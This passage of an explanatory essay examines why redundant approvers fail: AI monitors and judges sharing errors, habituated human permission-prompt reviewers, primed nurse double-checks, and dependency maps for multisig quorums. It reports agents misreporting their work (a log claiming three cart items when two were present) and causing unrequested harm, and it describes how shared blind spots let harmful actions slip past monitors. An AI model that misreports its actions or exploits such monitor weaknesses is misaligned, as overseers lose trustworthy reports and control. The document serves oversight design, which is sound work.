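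When two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer more often if they came from the same company, by about 2 percentage points on the first leaderboard and 7 on the second. More accurate models also made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. A Google model and one from the company Writer, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions both got wrong.

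Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also found that similarity between models rose with accuracy. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each one with models from other developers in its group. The trend appeared on both of the tests they used, even though their measure of similarity discounts the agreement that accuracy alone would produce.

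Question difficulty does not seem to explain why more accurate models make more similar errors. Accurate models get only the hardest questions wrong, but Goel and colleagues found that errors were only slightly more similar on harder questions. Mistakes in an answer key could also contribute to the trend, since accurate models that all give the right answer would all be marked wrong.

A pair of monitors with more correlated errors can still jointly miss fewer harmful actions. Suppose two weak monitors each miss 20% of harmful actions, with a correlation (φ) of 0.3 between their misses, while two stronger monitors each miss 5%, with a φ of 0.6. Both weak monitors miss 8.8% of harmful actions, and both strong ones miss 3.1%. The strong pair is safer, but its second monitor adds less, catching 38% of what the first misses compared with 56% in the weak pair.

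Shared errors also distort how models judge one another. Goel and colleagues had nine models mark other models' written answers as right or wrong without an answer key. After controlling for accuracy, they found that the judges still gave higher marks to models whose errors resembled their own. A large Qwen judge marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct but only 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model had scored ten points higher on a multiple-choice version of the questions.

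Kim and colleagues explain that a judge marks a wrong answer as correct when it would have given the same answer itself. A monitor could approve another model's mistake for the same reason.

The problem is probably worst when a model checks its own answers. *Verification Mirage* (2026) reports that, in a test with questions about medical images, every model was more likely to accept its own wrong answers than those of other models, after adjusting for how readily each model accepted answers in general. They were not told which model had written each answer. Using a different model as the checker should therefore help, but less so if the two models learned similar things.

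The rate at which two models agree when both are wrong is an imperfect guide to how monitors would perform, because it doesn't measure how often both are wrong. Also, if monitors can only approve or block, the only way to be wrong about a harmful action is to approve it, so two monitors that are both wrong always agree. For such monitors, the joint miss rate, which is the share of harmful actions that both approve, is more useful.

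### A panel of nine judges

Kohli's study of AI judges comes closer to measuring joint misses. Kohli tested nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on 1,000 pairs of sentences. Each model decided whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. For each pair, 100 people had already answered the same question, and Kohli treated their most common answer as correct.

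The average φ between judges was 0.391, which is why the panel of nine was worth only about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items. The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. If the judges had erred independently, all nine should have been wrong together on fewer than one item, and the majority should have been right about 94% of the time.

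On two other sets of 1,000 items, the best single judge beat the panel, by 84.2% to 77.7% and by 91.2% to 88.7%. Removing Gemini 2.5 Pro from the original panel raised accuracy by 1.3 points, because Gemini's errors closely matched those of Claude and GPT-4o and its vote mostly reinforced them.

Kohli tried several ways to make the judges more independent:

- Changing the wording of the instructions had almost no effect.
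- Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the average φ to 0.456.
- Keeping only the best judge from each of the seven families lowered the effective number to 1.93. The three most strongly correlated pairs all came from different families.
- Giving more accurate judges more weight, or using a standard statistical method to estimate each judge's reliability, closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and an independent one.

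Human annotators appeared to be about twice as independent as the AI judges. Kohli estimates an effective number of 4.0 to 5.8 for the humans and 2.2 to 2.5 for the AI judges on the same three sets.

This comparison probably understates how often humans share errors. Kohli drew ten answers at random from the pool for each item instead of following the same ten people throughout, so the estimate cannot reflect a group of people who share the same habits. The answer key also came from those annotators, so the comparison cannot detect a mistake that most of them share. If most of them misread a sentence, their misreading became the correct answer in the key, and any judge that read it properly was counted as wrong.

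Pairwise correlations can also understate how often all models fail together. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. All 67 gave a wrong answer on 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%. A statistical model that used the correlation between every pair predicted that this would happen on only 2.3%. With only 17 such problems, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 8%, but the gap is similar in kind to the one in the example of five approvers with shared software.

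### Pairs from different model families

A developer who can run only two monitors might choose them from different families, which are lines of related models such as Llama or Qwen. Gorbett and colleagues tested whether this helps, using 15 models from five families and five sets of true and false claims. They counted how often both models in a pair accepted the same false claim, which corresponds to two monitors missing the same problem.

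Each model's verdict was taken both from its own answer to whether the claim was true and from a probe. A probe is a simple classifier trained to use the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while reading the text, to predict whether a claim is true. A probe might detect that a claim is false even when the model's answer does not show it.

With one type of probe, the average correlation was 0.36 for pairs from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families, but joint acceptance of false claims differed little, at 9.8% within families and 8.9% across them. With the other type, the correlation was 0.42 within families and 0.35 across them, but joint acceptance was slightly higher across families, at 8.9% against 8.4%.

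This is partly because two families had only one model each. Those models could appear only in mixed pairs, and they were less accurate than average. When Gorbett and colleagues left them out, mixed pairs did about one point better with the first type of probe and no better with the second. Individual pairs differed far more, with joint acceptance ranging from 0.5% to 29%, so knowing that two models come from different families does little to predict how well they work together.

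Reading activations helped more: joint acceptance fell from 13.3% with the models' own answers to 9.1% with the first type of probe. The researchers compared the two at settings where both called the same share of claims true, so neither could do better just by rejecting more.

The gain came from the probes' greater accuracy, as they were no more independent. In the two-approver formula, the part expected under independence fell from 9.3% to 5.4%, while the part due to correlation fell only from 4.0% to 3.7%. Some of the probes' advantage may come from training, because the researchers fitted them on labelled examples and gave the models none.

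A second probe was still useful. On average, the less accurate probe in a pair rejected about 40% of the false claims that the more accurate one had accepted.

### Judges built in different ways

Model families differ in their training but mostly work alike. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared judges whose designs differ more. Ordinary language models reason in text before they give a verdict, while decision models write no text and only return a probability for each permitted answer. The study compared two decision models, TypeSafe's Jev and Perplexity's Decider, with three language models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. All five graded the same student work, chatbot replies and other texts against written criteria, and the researchers compared their grades with human ones.

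The decision models were often about as accurate as the language models and much cheaper. But on Jev's most confident errors, 96% of the language models' verdicts gave the same wrong grade. The expected figure was 50%, based on how often each language model gave that wrong grade to other work that deserved the same mark. On the Decider's most confident errors, 86.5% of the verdicts gave the same wrong grade, compared with an expected 48%. More expensive models from the same three companies also repeated most of these errors.

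Results on essays by English learners show why joint misses matter more than identical answers. The language models repeated the Decider's confident errors no more often than expected, but all 36 of their verdicts on those errors were wrong, often because they gave even lower grades than the Decider had.

Some of the shared errors may be reasonable disagreements with the human graders. Of Jev's 72 most confident errors on work with several human graders, 62 were on work the humans had disagreed about. The graders may also have followed conventions that the written criteria left out, so every AI judge would have lacked the same information.

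The judges may also have learned from a common source. Perplexity's published training code uses an OpenAI model to label some of the Decider's training examples, and one of the three language-model judges belongs to the same OpenAI series. Two companies can sell products trained partly on the same source, and a buyer may have no way of knowing.

These overlaps weaken a common way to save money, where a cheap judge handles the cases it is confident about and passes the rest to a better one. Rao and Callison-Burch found that this arrangement often cut costs by more than half. But when the second judge was one of the study's cheaper language models, the arrangement beat the best single judge by at most 2.7 percentage points, even with the confidence threshold chosen in hindsight. The first judge's confident errors never reach the better judge, which would have repeated most of them anyway when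 Jev was the first judge.

### More diversity or more accuracy

A developer who can either replace a monitor with one from a different family or pay for a more accurate one may gain more from accuracy. Gorbett and colleagues found that accuracy accounted for almost all of the improvement from probes. Kohli's best judge did at least as well as the whole panel. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority answer from 15 models was right 84% of the time, while the best single model was right more than 90% of the time.

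Chen found that, among groups of similar quality, different models with less correlated errors beat repeated answers from one model. But combining models rarely beat using the best one alone unless there was some indication of which model to trust on a given question. On one mixed set of questions, the best model answered 92.3% correctly, and at least one of 15 models was right on 96.7%. Automatic systems for choosing the right model closed less than a tenth of that gap.

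The disagreement is partly about how accurate the monitors already are. The table applies the two-approver formula to the drop in correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 that Gorbett and colleagues measured, assuming both monitors have the same miss rate.

| Each monitor misses | Joint misses at φ = 0.36 | Joint misses at φ = 0.26 | Reduction | Share of joint misses due to correlation at φ = 0.36 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
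| 20% | 9.8% | 8.2% | 16% | 59% |
| 10% | 4.2% | 3.3% | 21% | 76% |
| 1% | 0.37% | 0.27% | 27% | 97% |

When each monitor misses 20%, cutting one monitor's miss rate by a quarter reduces joint misses as much as the greater diversity does, but when each misses only 1%, the cut has to be about half. Gorbett and colleagues studied readers with fairly high error rates, so their advice to look beyond family labels may undervalue diversity for very accurate monitors. Unfortunately, Kim and colleagues and Goel and colleagues both found that the most accurate models make the most similar errors.

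The effect of adding a monitor also depends on the approval rule. Most comparisons between a panel and its best member use majority voting, in which several weak judges can outvote a strong one. If any single monitor can veto an action, an extra monitor changes the outcome only when it blocks something harmful that the others missed or something harmless that they would have allowed.

In Kohli's data, the best judge alone gave 282 wrong answers on the 1,000 items. A panel that accepted only unanimous answers would have let through just 29 wrong answers, but it would also have held up 681 items, including 428 that the best judge had answered correctly. A system that sent about two-thirds of all actions to a human reviewer would be hard to run.

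A single judge that refused every doubtful case would also let fewer errors through, so diversity does not account for the whole drop from 282 to 29. A fair test has to hold the number of approvals constant, as Gorbett and colleagues did when they compared probes with answers.

### From grading answers to watching agents

In nearly all of these experiments, models answered questions, judged claims or graded text. None measured how often two monitors miss the same harmful action by an AI agent. Most also count all wrong answers together, without separating those that resemble approving something harmful from those that resemble blocking something harmless. Gorbett and colleagues' count of accepted false claims comes closest to the measure a monitor's operator needs, but those claims came from fixed test sets, not from another model's work.

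*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested something closer to a review of an agent's output. A model, apparently Claude Opus 4.6, produced 30 pieces of code, tutorials and scripts, each with five planted errors. Two fresh reviews by the same model together found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by that model and one by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 together found 56.7%.

Two reviews by GPT-5.4 did not find significantly fewer errors than the mixed pair, so the gain may have come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer rather than from diversity. A cheaper outside model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, did no better than the original model reviewing its own work. The study is small, and Song could not verify all the records of the same-model reviews, so it offers only modest support for either side.

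Monitors can also differ in what they examine. In the experiments with questions and claims, every model read the same short text. *VeriHarness* (2026) argues that on long tasks even a second copy of the same model can catch errors, because it can focus on one claim, look up a source or repeat a calculation. Monitors might therefore share fewer errors than these experiments suggest if they gather their own evidence, and more if they all read the same log or summary. The signers at Bybit shared an error in this way when they read the same web page.

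The test inputs in these experiments came from random generators, exams and existing collections of text, and nobody chose them to defeat a particular group of models. A person or AI system that wanted a harmful action approved would have reason to look for the hardest cases, so the joint miss rate under attack could be much higher than any of the averages measured.

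## Why a second human signature often adds little

The conditions under which people sign can make a second signature worth far less than the first, even when both signers are honest and competent. Someone who signs off on payments, medicines or an agent's commands may have approved dozens of similar requests that day, may know that a colleague has already agreed, and often reads a description that the requester supplied. Kohli's comparison seems to support asking for human signatures, because people's errors were about twice as independent as those of AI judges, but those people were labelling sentences for a dataset.

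### Habituation to prompts

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, can ask its user for permission before it runs a command. In August 2026 the company announced that it would replace most of these prompts with a classifier, a model that blocks actions it classifies as dangerous. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) supports the change with an experiment on how well people answer the prompts.

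Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. They worked in a test environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no harm, because only the text had changed.

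The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%, and let through only six that testers had caught. Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat.

Each tester saw only one planted command, so the early and late figures come from different people. If the timing of the command was not random, the testers who got through 50 prompts may have been quicker to click from the start, and habituation would explain less of the drop.

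At these rates, a second signature would add little even if the two signers' errors were independent. Two average testers would together catch 25% of the dangerous commands, and two who had each answered 50 prompts would catch just under 10%. Matching the classifier would take about 15 average testers, each with a veto.

Requiring a second signature can even reduce safety. Suppose two reviewers split a day's prompts between them, and each catches 17% of the dangerous commands. If both must now sign every prompt, each has twice as many to review. If the extra work lowers their catch rates to 5%, together they would stop just under 10% of the dangerous commands, compared with 17% when each prompt had a single reviewer.

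Anthropic also reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts in ordinary work. Most commands are harmless, so even a perfect reviewer would approve nearly all of them, and the high rate doesn't prove carelessness. But many users also try to avoid the prompts. By June 2026 about half of those who ran Claude Code from the command line had written rules that approved some commands in advance, and a quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips the prompts.

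The experiment's results warrant caution because Anthropic sells Claude Code and the testers had no projects of their own at risk. A developer whose own files were in danger might read more carefully. Anthropic also gives no false-alarm rate for the experiment, which matters because a classifier that blocked every command would have caught 100%.

Evidence from real work shows a smaller gap in the same direction. Anthropic had a model grade sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had already flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the classifier. The classifier was not yet the default, so the two groups of users may have been doing different kinds of work.

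Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, modelled what happens when every request tires the reviewer a little. A guard program gives each of an agent's actions a risk score and sends those above a threshold to a person. That person catches every dangerous action among the first C requests, where C is the reviewer's capacity. After that, reliability falls by two percentage points per request until it reaches 20%:

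r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

Here ℓ is the number of requests so far. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer catches 80% of dangerous actions at the 35th request and 20% from the 65th onwards.

Turan applied this to 125 hand-labelled actions, many of them deliberately ambiguous. Dangerous actions run unchecked if the guard sends too few actions to the reviewer, but sending too many tires the reviewer, who then approves the dangerous ones.

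| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share of actions to send | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if the guard sends everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 requests | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 requests | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 requests | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Turan says that this pattern follows from the assumed fatigue curve and isn't a finding about real people. Anthropic's figures suggest that fresh reviewers are much less reliable than those in the model, since testers missed most dangerous commands even early in a session. But the figures do support the assumption that reviewers catch less as they see more prompts.

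Whether sending fewer requests helps depends on how well the guard chooses them. Suppose an agent proposes 200 commands a day, four of them dangerous. A reviewer who sees all 200 and catches 5% of the dangerous ones stops one every five days on average. If a guard sends only 20 commands, including three of the dangerous ones, and the less tired reviewer catches 17% of those three, the reviewer stops about one every two days. The reviewer stops more dangerous commands overall, even though the fourth runs without review. If the guard sent only one of the four, the reviewer would stop slightly fewer than before at the same 17% catch rate.

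### Priming by an earlier approver

Many hospitals require two nurses to check certain medicines before a patient receives them. The second nurse is supposed to begin the check without expecting a particular answer.

In 2016, trained observers watched 298 nurses at a children's hospital in Sydney give 5,140 doses of medicine. The hospital's policy told nurses not to share any details about a medicine before or during the double-check. The observers called a check primed if one nurse gave the other a detail such as the drug's name. A nurse who has just heard "five milligrams" is likely to see that dose when checking the syringe.

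The policy required a double-check for 3,563 of the doses. Nurses did a primed check on 92.5% of these and an incomplete check or none on 6.5%. Only 36 doses, or 1%, got a fully independent check. A manager who counted second signatures would have concluded that the policy was working well.

A reviewer who did not know which doses had been double-checked then compared the observers' records with the patients' charts. There were 72 errors per 100 double-checked doses and 71 per 100 of the others, counting departures from hospital procedure as well as wrong drugs and doses. After adjustment for differences between nurses, patients and circumstances, double-checking was associated with 11% lower odds of an error, but the plausible range ran from 35% lower to 21% higher. The data don't rule out a modest benefit, especially as only 231 doses were available for comparison. Each check took an average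 of 6.4 minutes of the second nurse's time, or about 133 nurse-hours a day across the hospital.

Nurses also chose to double-check 416 of the 1,577 doses for which the policy did not require it. These doses had 29 errors per 100, compared with 37 per 100 for those that were not double-checked, and the difference was statistically significant after adjustment. Nearly all of these voluntary checks were also primed, so priming does not make a check worthless. A nurse who asks for a check because of a doubt probably gets a more careful one than a nurse who asks because the policy requires it. But the doses nurses chose to check may also have differed from the rest in ways the adjustment did not cover.

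*Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 14 studies of why nurses skip or weaken double checks of medicines. The reasons include interruptions, heavy workloads, crowded medication rooms and the lack of a free colleague. Junior nurses may also hesitate to question a medicine that a senior nurse has prepared, so the second signature then mostly reflects the first nurse's rank. Zhao and colleagues note that research often measures whether someone documented a second check, which is weak evidence that the person checked independently. A multisig contract has the same limitation when it counts signatures.

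Seeing earlier answers can mislead people even when nobody is in a hurry. In *Social Influence Undermines the Wisdom of the Crowd in Sequential Decision-Making*, Frey and van de Rijt compared groups whose members answered independently with groups whose members could see earlier answers. In the first four sessions, the majority was right on 21 to 24 of 25 questions in the independent groups and on 17 to 21 in the groups that saw earlier answers. The independent groups did better in every session except one, which was a tie. When people copy an early mistake, later votes add very little information, even though the vote count keeps rising.

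### Reliance on the agent's own summary

The requester can also prime an approver. A person who reviews an AI agent's work usually starts from the agent's own account of it. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how such accounts affect people's ability to find errors. The studies used Magentic-UI, a system whose agent works in a web browser and lists its steps next to screenshots. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

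In the first study, participants supervised the agent on three tasks at once. One was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes instead of daily tickets. Ten of the 12 completed attempts produced a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it, and only three participants noticed. On another task, the log recorded that the agent had put three items into a shopping cart. The participant believed the log, but the cart contained two items.

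The second study compared three shorter displays of finished work. Participants recognised wrong answers 39% of the time with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a cited text justifying the answer, and 65% with a specification listing the answer's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The displays covered different tasks, which may explain some of this gap. But participants who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process looked reasonable, and the flowchart focused most on process and gave the least detail.

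For the third study, the researchers combined the better ideas in one display. It marked each requirement with a green tick, a yellow question mark or a red cross, and linked it to the relevant step. Participants who correctly rejected a wrong answer took an average of 230 seconds with the new display and 271 with the ordinary list of steps. Overall accuracy was 77% with the new display and 73% with the list.

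The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either display. Accuracy was slightly higher with the clearer display only because participants rejected fewer correct answers. Their confidence in the wrong answers they accepted, however, rose from 3.6 to 4.8 on a seven-point scale. These figures are imprecise because there were so few participants, but they provide no evidence that the clearer display helped people catch more errors.

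The green ticks may be part of the reason. The researchers made them by hand from the agent's own record, so if the agent wrongly recorded a requirement as complete, the display showed a tick, and a second reviewer would have seen the same one. Two people who read one summary are in much the same position as Bybit's signers, except that an honest mistake by the agent can mislead them both without any tampering.

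*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. These shortcuts save time and are usually right. They fail when the agent departs from its plan or the tests do not cover the fault, and a second developer with the same habits would miss the same problem.

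Participants in the third study could open a browser and do the task themselves, and many did. That is close to an independent check, but several said they would not do this in everyday use. A reviewer who repeats all of the agent's work also loses most of the time the agent was supposed to save.

### Leaving the work to the other reviewer

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States hurried to put more guards at its nuclear sites. Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that this could make the sites less secure. A larger force is more likely to include someone working with attackers. Each guard may try less hard because others are on duty, and managers who feel safer may take bigger risks.

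Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, replied to the second of these arguments by changing its numbers. In Sagan's example, a lone guard is 75% effective, and each additional guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Bunn thought it more plausible that each would lower it by a fixed proportion. The table shows the chance that at least one guard succeeds, if the guards otherwise act independently.

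| Guards | Each addition costs everyone 15 percentage points | Each addition cuts everyone's effectiveness by 15% | Each addition cuts everyone's effectiveness by 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

Security collapses only under Sagan's assumption. Even then, the second guard adds 9 points, compared with 19 if both guards worked at full effort. Bunn also pointed out that larger forces have advantages. A site needs enough staff to apply a two-person rule, and guards who expect to win are more likely to fight.

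Neither side had data on how strong these effects are. In a talk published as CISAC's *Insider Threats* (2017), Sagan said the exchange had made him and Bunn realise that good empirical work on insider threats was lacking. *How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) tested Sagan's ideas in a computer simulation. In the simulation, common-mode error, in which one failure affects the whole force, could make extra guards counterproductive. Shirking wasted effort and made the common-mode problem worse. These results can show that Sagan's argument is coherent, but they don't measure how much real people shirk.

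Psychologists use the term social loafing for putting less effort into a shared task than into the same task done alone. Laboratory experiments can measure it, at least over an hour or so. In *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation* (2016), Cymek, Jahn and Manzey had 36 people run a simulated control room for a chemical plant. One of their jobs was to check an automated system's 144 diagnoses against the raw data. The instructions led some participants to believe they alone were responsible for this job, and others to believe they shared it with the person at the next workstation.

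People who worked alone fully checked 112 diagnoses on average, while those with a partner each checked 85. Pairs covered 125 on average, counting every diagnosis that at least one partner fully checked. They would have covered about 137 if the partners had worked independently and each checked as many as people working alone.

In the experiment by Cymek and colleagues, pairs checked 125 diagnoses and left 19 unchecked, while people working alone checked 112 and left 32 unchecked. The difference was not statistically significant, so Cymek and colleagues conclude that four eyes do not necessarily see more than two. This is a little too pessimistic, because an experiment with 36 participants could easily fail to confirm a real benefit of that size. The experiment does show that the second person added much less than a second full effort would have.

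The same problem appears when the first checker is a machine. In *Lean back or lean in?* (2023), 42 students searched 320 pictures of circuit boards for defects. Some students got boards that a robot had supposedly inspected and marked, and the others got unmarked boards. The robot's marks were perfect until the last quarter of the session, when it missed five defects. Students who worked after the robot found an average of 3.3 of those five, compared with 4.2 for students who worked alone.

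The two groups spent the same time searching, uncovered about the same area of each board and reported similar effort. The students who followed the robot seem to have looked at the defects without noticing them, so a supervisor who timed their work would have found nothing wrong. They caught 66% of the robot's misses (the conditional catch rate), while someone working alone would have caught 85% of the same defects. That is a real loss, but a reviewer who catches two-thirds of what a machine misses is still well worth having. The evidence is thin, because it comes from five defects per student.

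Some organisations want a second signature mainly to prevent corruption, following the four-eyes principle that two people must agree to a decision. Experiments give this principle mixed support. *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab* (Schickora) found that corrupt behaviour increased when pairs, who could exchange messages, made the decisions in a corruption game. *Do two bribe less than one?* (Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch, 2019) tested pairs in the role of the briber. The rule had no effect when people played once but reduced bribes when they played repeatedly.

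Both games weaken the assumption, common in guidance on separation of duties, that a second person makes wrongdoing much less likely, since two people who decide together can talk each other into it as well as out of it. But neither game closely resembles a multisig wallet or a review of an agent's commands, where each person can sign alone.

### When a second review works better

None of these effects is fixed. Claude Code users approve nearly all permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents. Plans appear less often than commands, describe the work in ordinary language and concern something the user has an opinion on. So the same kind of user can engage with a request when it seems worth reading, but the 39% figure doesn't show that they would catch a dangerous one. People also reject harmless plans that aren't what they wanted, and a sensible plan can still lead to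 a harmful command.

Individual accountability seems to help. In two further experiments in *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018), Cymek told some of the paired participants that they would receive feedback on their own performance. Pairs who expected only a team result found 25% fewer failures per person than people working alone, and their combined performance was no better than one person's. Those who expected individual feedback monitored about as well as people working alone, so the pair did better than either member. An approval system that records only whether a request passed gives its reviewers much the same incentive as participants had in the earlier experiment, where they knew that a check by either partner would count for both.

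Double-checks can also catch planted errors. Douglass and colleagues randomly assigned 43 pairs of emergency and intensive-care nurses to single or double checks in a simulation. Seven of the 21 pairs who double-checked found the errors, compared with two of the 22 in the single-check group. The sample was small, and two-thirds of the double-checking pairs still missed the errors.

Several authors would therefore prefer fewer, better-supported reviews. Zhao and colleagues recommend reserving independent double-checks for higher-risk situations and making sure a second nurse is available. Training combined with reminders, or with audits based on barcode scans, improved adherence in some hospitals, although few studies have evaluated such measures. Mitchell and colleagues suggest rotating the people who oversee agents, training them to recognise fatigue, and adding deliberate pauses at important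 points. Anthropic still advises users to review Claude's actions personally before high-stakes changes to production infrastructure.

It is much less certain how far independence itself would improve human review. The Sydney hospital had a written policy and a flow chart, and its nurses almost always carried out the second check. Yet only 43 of the 5,140 doses received an independent check, too few to test whether such checks prevent errors.

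## How to measure whether approvers are independent

The researchers learned that the Sydney hospital's double-checks were almost never independent by having observers watch and listen to the nurses. They could not have learned this from the hospital's records, because a primed check leaves the same two signatures as an independent one. Other organisations can measure how independent their approvers are by mapping what the approvers share, comparing their errors on cases with known answers, and running seeded tests, in which they plant bad but harmless requests and record who notices. Mapping first makes sense because it takes little effort and shows which comparisons and tests are worth running.

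### Mapping what approvers share

A dependency map lists, for each approver, the components whose failure could lead that approver to consent wrongly. For example, if a company requires three of five approvers to consent to any large payment, its map would list these components for all five.

| Approver | Display | Data | Operator and credentials | Vendor or training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treasurer | Payments page | Supplier database | Company login | Company course |
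| Controller | Payments page | Supplier database | Company login | Company course |
| Outside accountant | Own software | Bank records | Accounting firm's login | Accounting firm |
| Monitor A | None | Supplier database | Company login | Vendor P |
| Monitor B | None | Bank records | Security firm's login | Vendor P |

The company then works out which approvers each component can affect, and looks for the smallest set of components that can affect three of them. Here one component is enough. A false entry in the supplier database could mislead the treasurer, the controller and Monitor A, and an intruder who controlled the company's logins could affect the same three.

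He and Yu (2026), in *The Illusion of Independent Quorums*, formally define this number and call it the structural epistemic cut. Let h(s) be the largest number of approvers that any set of s faults can reach. Under a k-of-n rule, the cut is the smallest s for which h(s) is at least k. If no single fault reaches more than r approvers, the cut is at least k/r, rounded up. It is at most k, because each approver can also fail alone.

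In the payment example r is 3, so the cut is one under a 3-of-5 rule. Under a 4-of-5 or 5-of-5 rule it is two, because no single component reaches four approvers, but the supplier database and the bank records together reach all five. Requiring five approvals instead of four only reduces the number of pairs of components an attacker can choose from.

He and Yu also prove that adding approvers without raising the threshold cannot increase the cut. When a company adds a sixth approver to a 3-of-5 rule, the three people or monitors who could already approve a bad payment still can. To improve the rule, the company has to separate its existing approvers or require more approvals.

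Separating approvers is easy to get wrong. Suppose the company has the security firm run Monitor A and switches it to the bank records. Only two approvers now depend on the supplier database, but three depend on the bank records, so one component is still enough. The cut rises to two only if Monitor A uses another source, such as confirmations from the suppliers.

The answer also depends on which components the company thinks to list. In an example from He and Yu, two reviewers who use separate data services must both approve. The cut appears to be two, but it is one if both services query the same database. Discovering another shared component can lower the cut or leave it unchanged, but cannot raise it, so an incomplete list can overstate the cut but never understate it. To correct for this, He and Yu treat an unknown dependency as a shared one. This will sometimes be unfair to a well-separated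 approver with poor documentation, but its operator can fix that by supplying the missing information.

*Crawling the MobileCoin Quorum System* (2021) shows how much the choice of column can matter. It examined ten servers in the network of the cryptocurrency MobileCoin, each of which needed agreement from at least seven of the other nine. The network looked hard to disrupt when the servers were counted separately. But grouping them by internet provider showed that Microsoft alone could halt the network or split it into parts that disagreed, and grouping them by country showed that the Netherlands alone could halt it. *The Sum of Its Parts* (2020), which had applied the same kind of analysis to the payment network Stellar, notes that each way of grouping the machines reveals different threats.

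The company should run the search for both wrongly approved payments and halted payments, because they are separate risks. Under its 4-of-5 rule, an attacker would need to compromise two components to get a bad payment approved, but a broken payments page alone would prevent two approvers from signing and stop every payment.

### Scoring the map

*Lessons Not Learned* (Ahmadvand, Dobaczewski and Bouzerand, 2026) turns such a map into a score for cross-chain bridges. One of its 26 weighted questions is whether a bridge's verifiers share an organisation, an infrastructure account, an upstream provider or the software that reads the other blockchain. A bridge gets the top score of 5 only if its verifiers differ in all four respects, and 1 if most of its verifiers share at least two. The worst of the four determines the score, so a bridge gets no credit for using five separate companies as verifiers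 if they all rely on one data provider.

The question comes with a warning that "distinct addresses do not establish independence". Assessors may use blockchain records if these reveal a relationship. Otherwise, they need statements from the operators. A verifier whose operator they cannot identify scores 2.

Another question covers the data that verifiers rely on. Verifiers get the top score if they consult at least three providers, compare the contents of their answers, and stop if the check fails. A verifier that silently falls back on its remaining sources scores 2. LayerZero's verifier did something close to this when attackers flooded its outside provider. The researchers' automatic analyser cannot score verifiers on this question because the blockchain does not record which providers they use.

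Ahmadvand and colleagues applied their criteria to 29 past thefts and near misses that resulted from how a bridge was set up, not from faulty code. In 28 of them, the bridge had a weakness that the criteria treat as fatal. This is limited evidence for the criteria, because the researchers drew them up from the same incidents. More usefully, the weakness was visible on the blockchain beforehand in 21 of the 29 cases, so a map made from public records would often have been enough to reveal it.

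A map also goes out of date. KelpDAO's bridge required two verifiers until someone reduced the number to one. The researchers' system therefore reassesses a bridge whenever its signers, code or limits change. Reassessment may still come too late when attackers make the change themselves. At a project called DIMO, the theft came 24 seconds after a malicious upgrade.

Safety engineers have used scored checklists to estimate dependence for much longer. Interoperable Europe's *IEC 61508-6:2010* describes an annex to the industrial safety standard with a method for quantifying hardware-related common-cause failures. SINTEF's *Common cause failures in safety instrumented systems* covers this method and others for estimating β, the share of a component's failures that come from common causes. In BETAPLUS, a related checklist, engineers answer questions about the equipment and convert the points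 from their answers into an estimate of β.

*Scoring Criteria for BETAPLUS Common Cause Model*, from Reliability, Maintainability and Risk, gives sample scores for such a checklist. In one of its two scoring columns, putting two channels on separate circuit boards earns up to 85 points, separate racks earn 90, and separate rooms or buildings earn 95. Combining an electronic channel with a mechanical one earns up to 100, while combining a processor with hardwired electronics earns 70.

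These points would be misleading for approvers. LayerZero's two internal data nodes would have scored well on physical separation, although the same intruders reached both. The questions behind the points are more useful. *BETAPLUS CCF Model, Scoring Criteria* includes a question on whether separate people developed the channels from separate requirements without communicating. Knight and Leveson's students worked separately and did not discuss the program, but they all worked from the same specification. To apply the question to two AI monitors, a company could find out who wrote their instructions.

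### What a map leaves out

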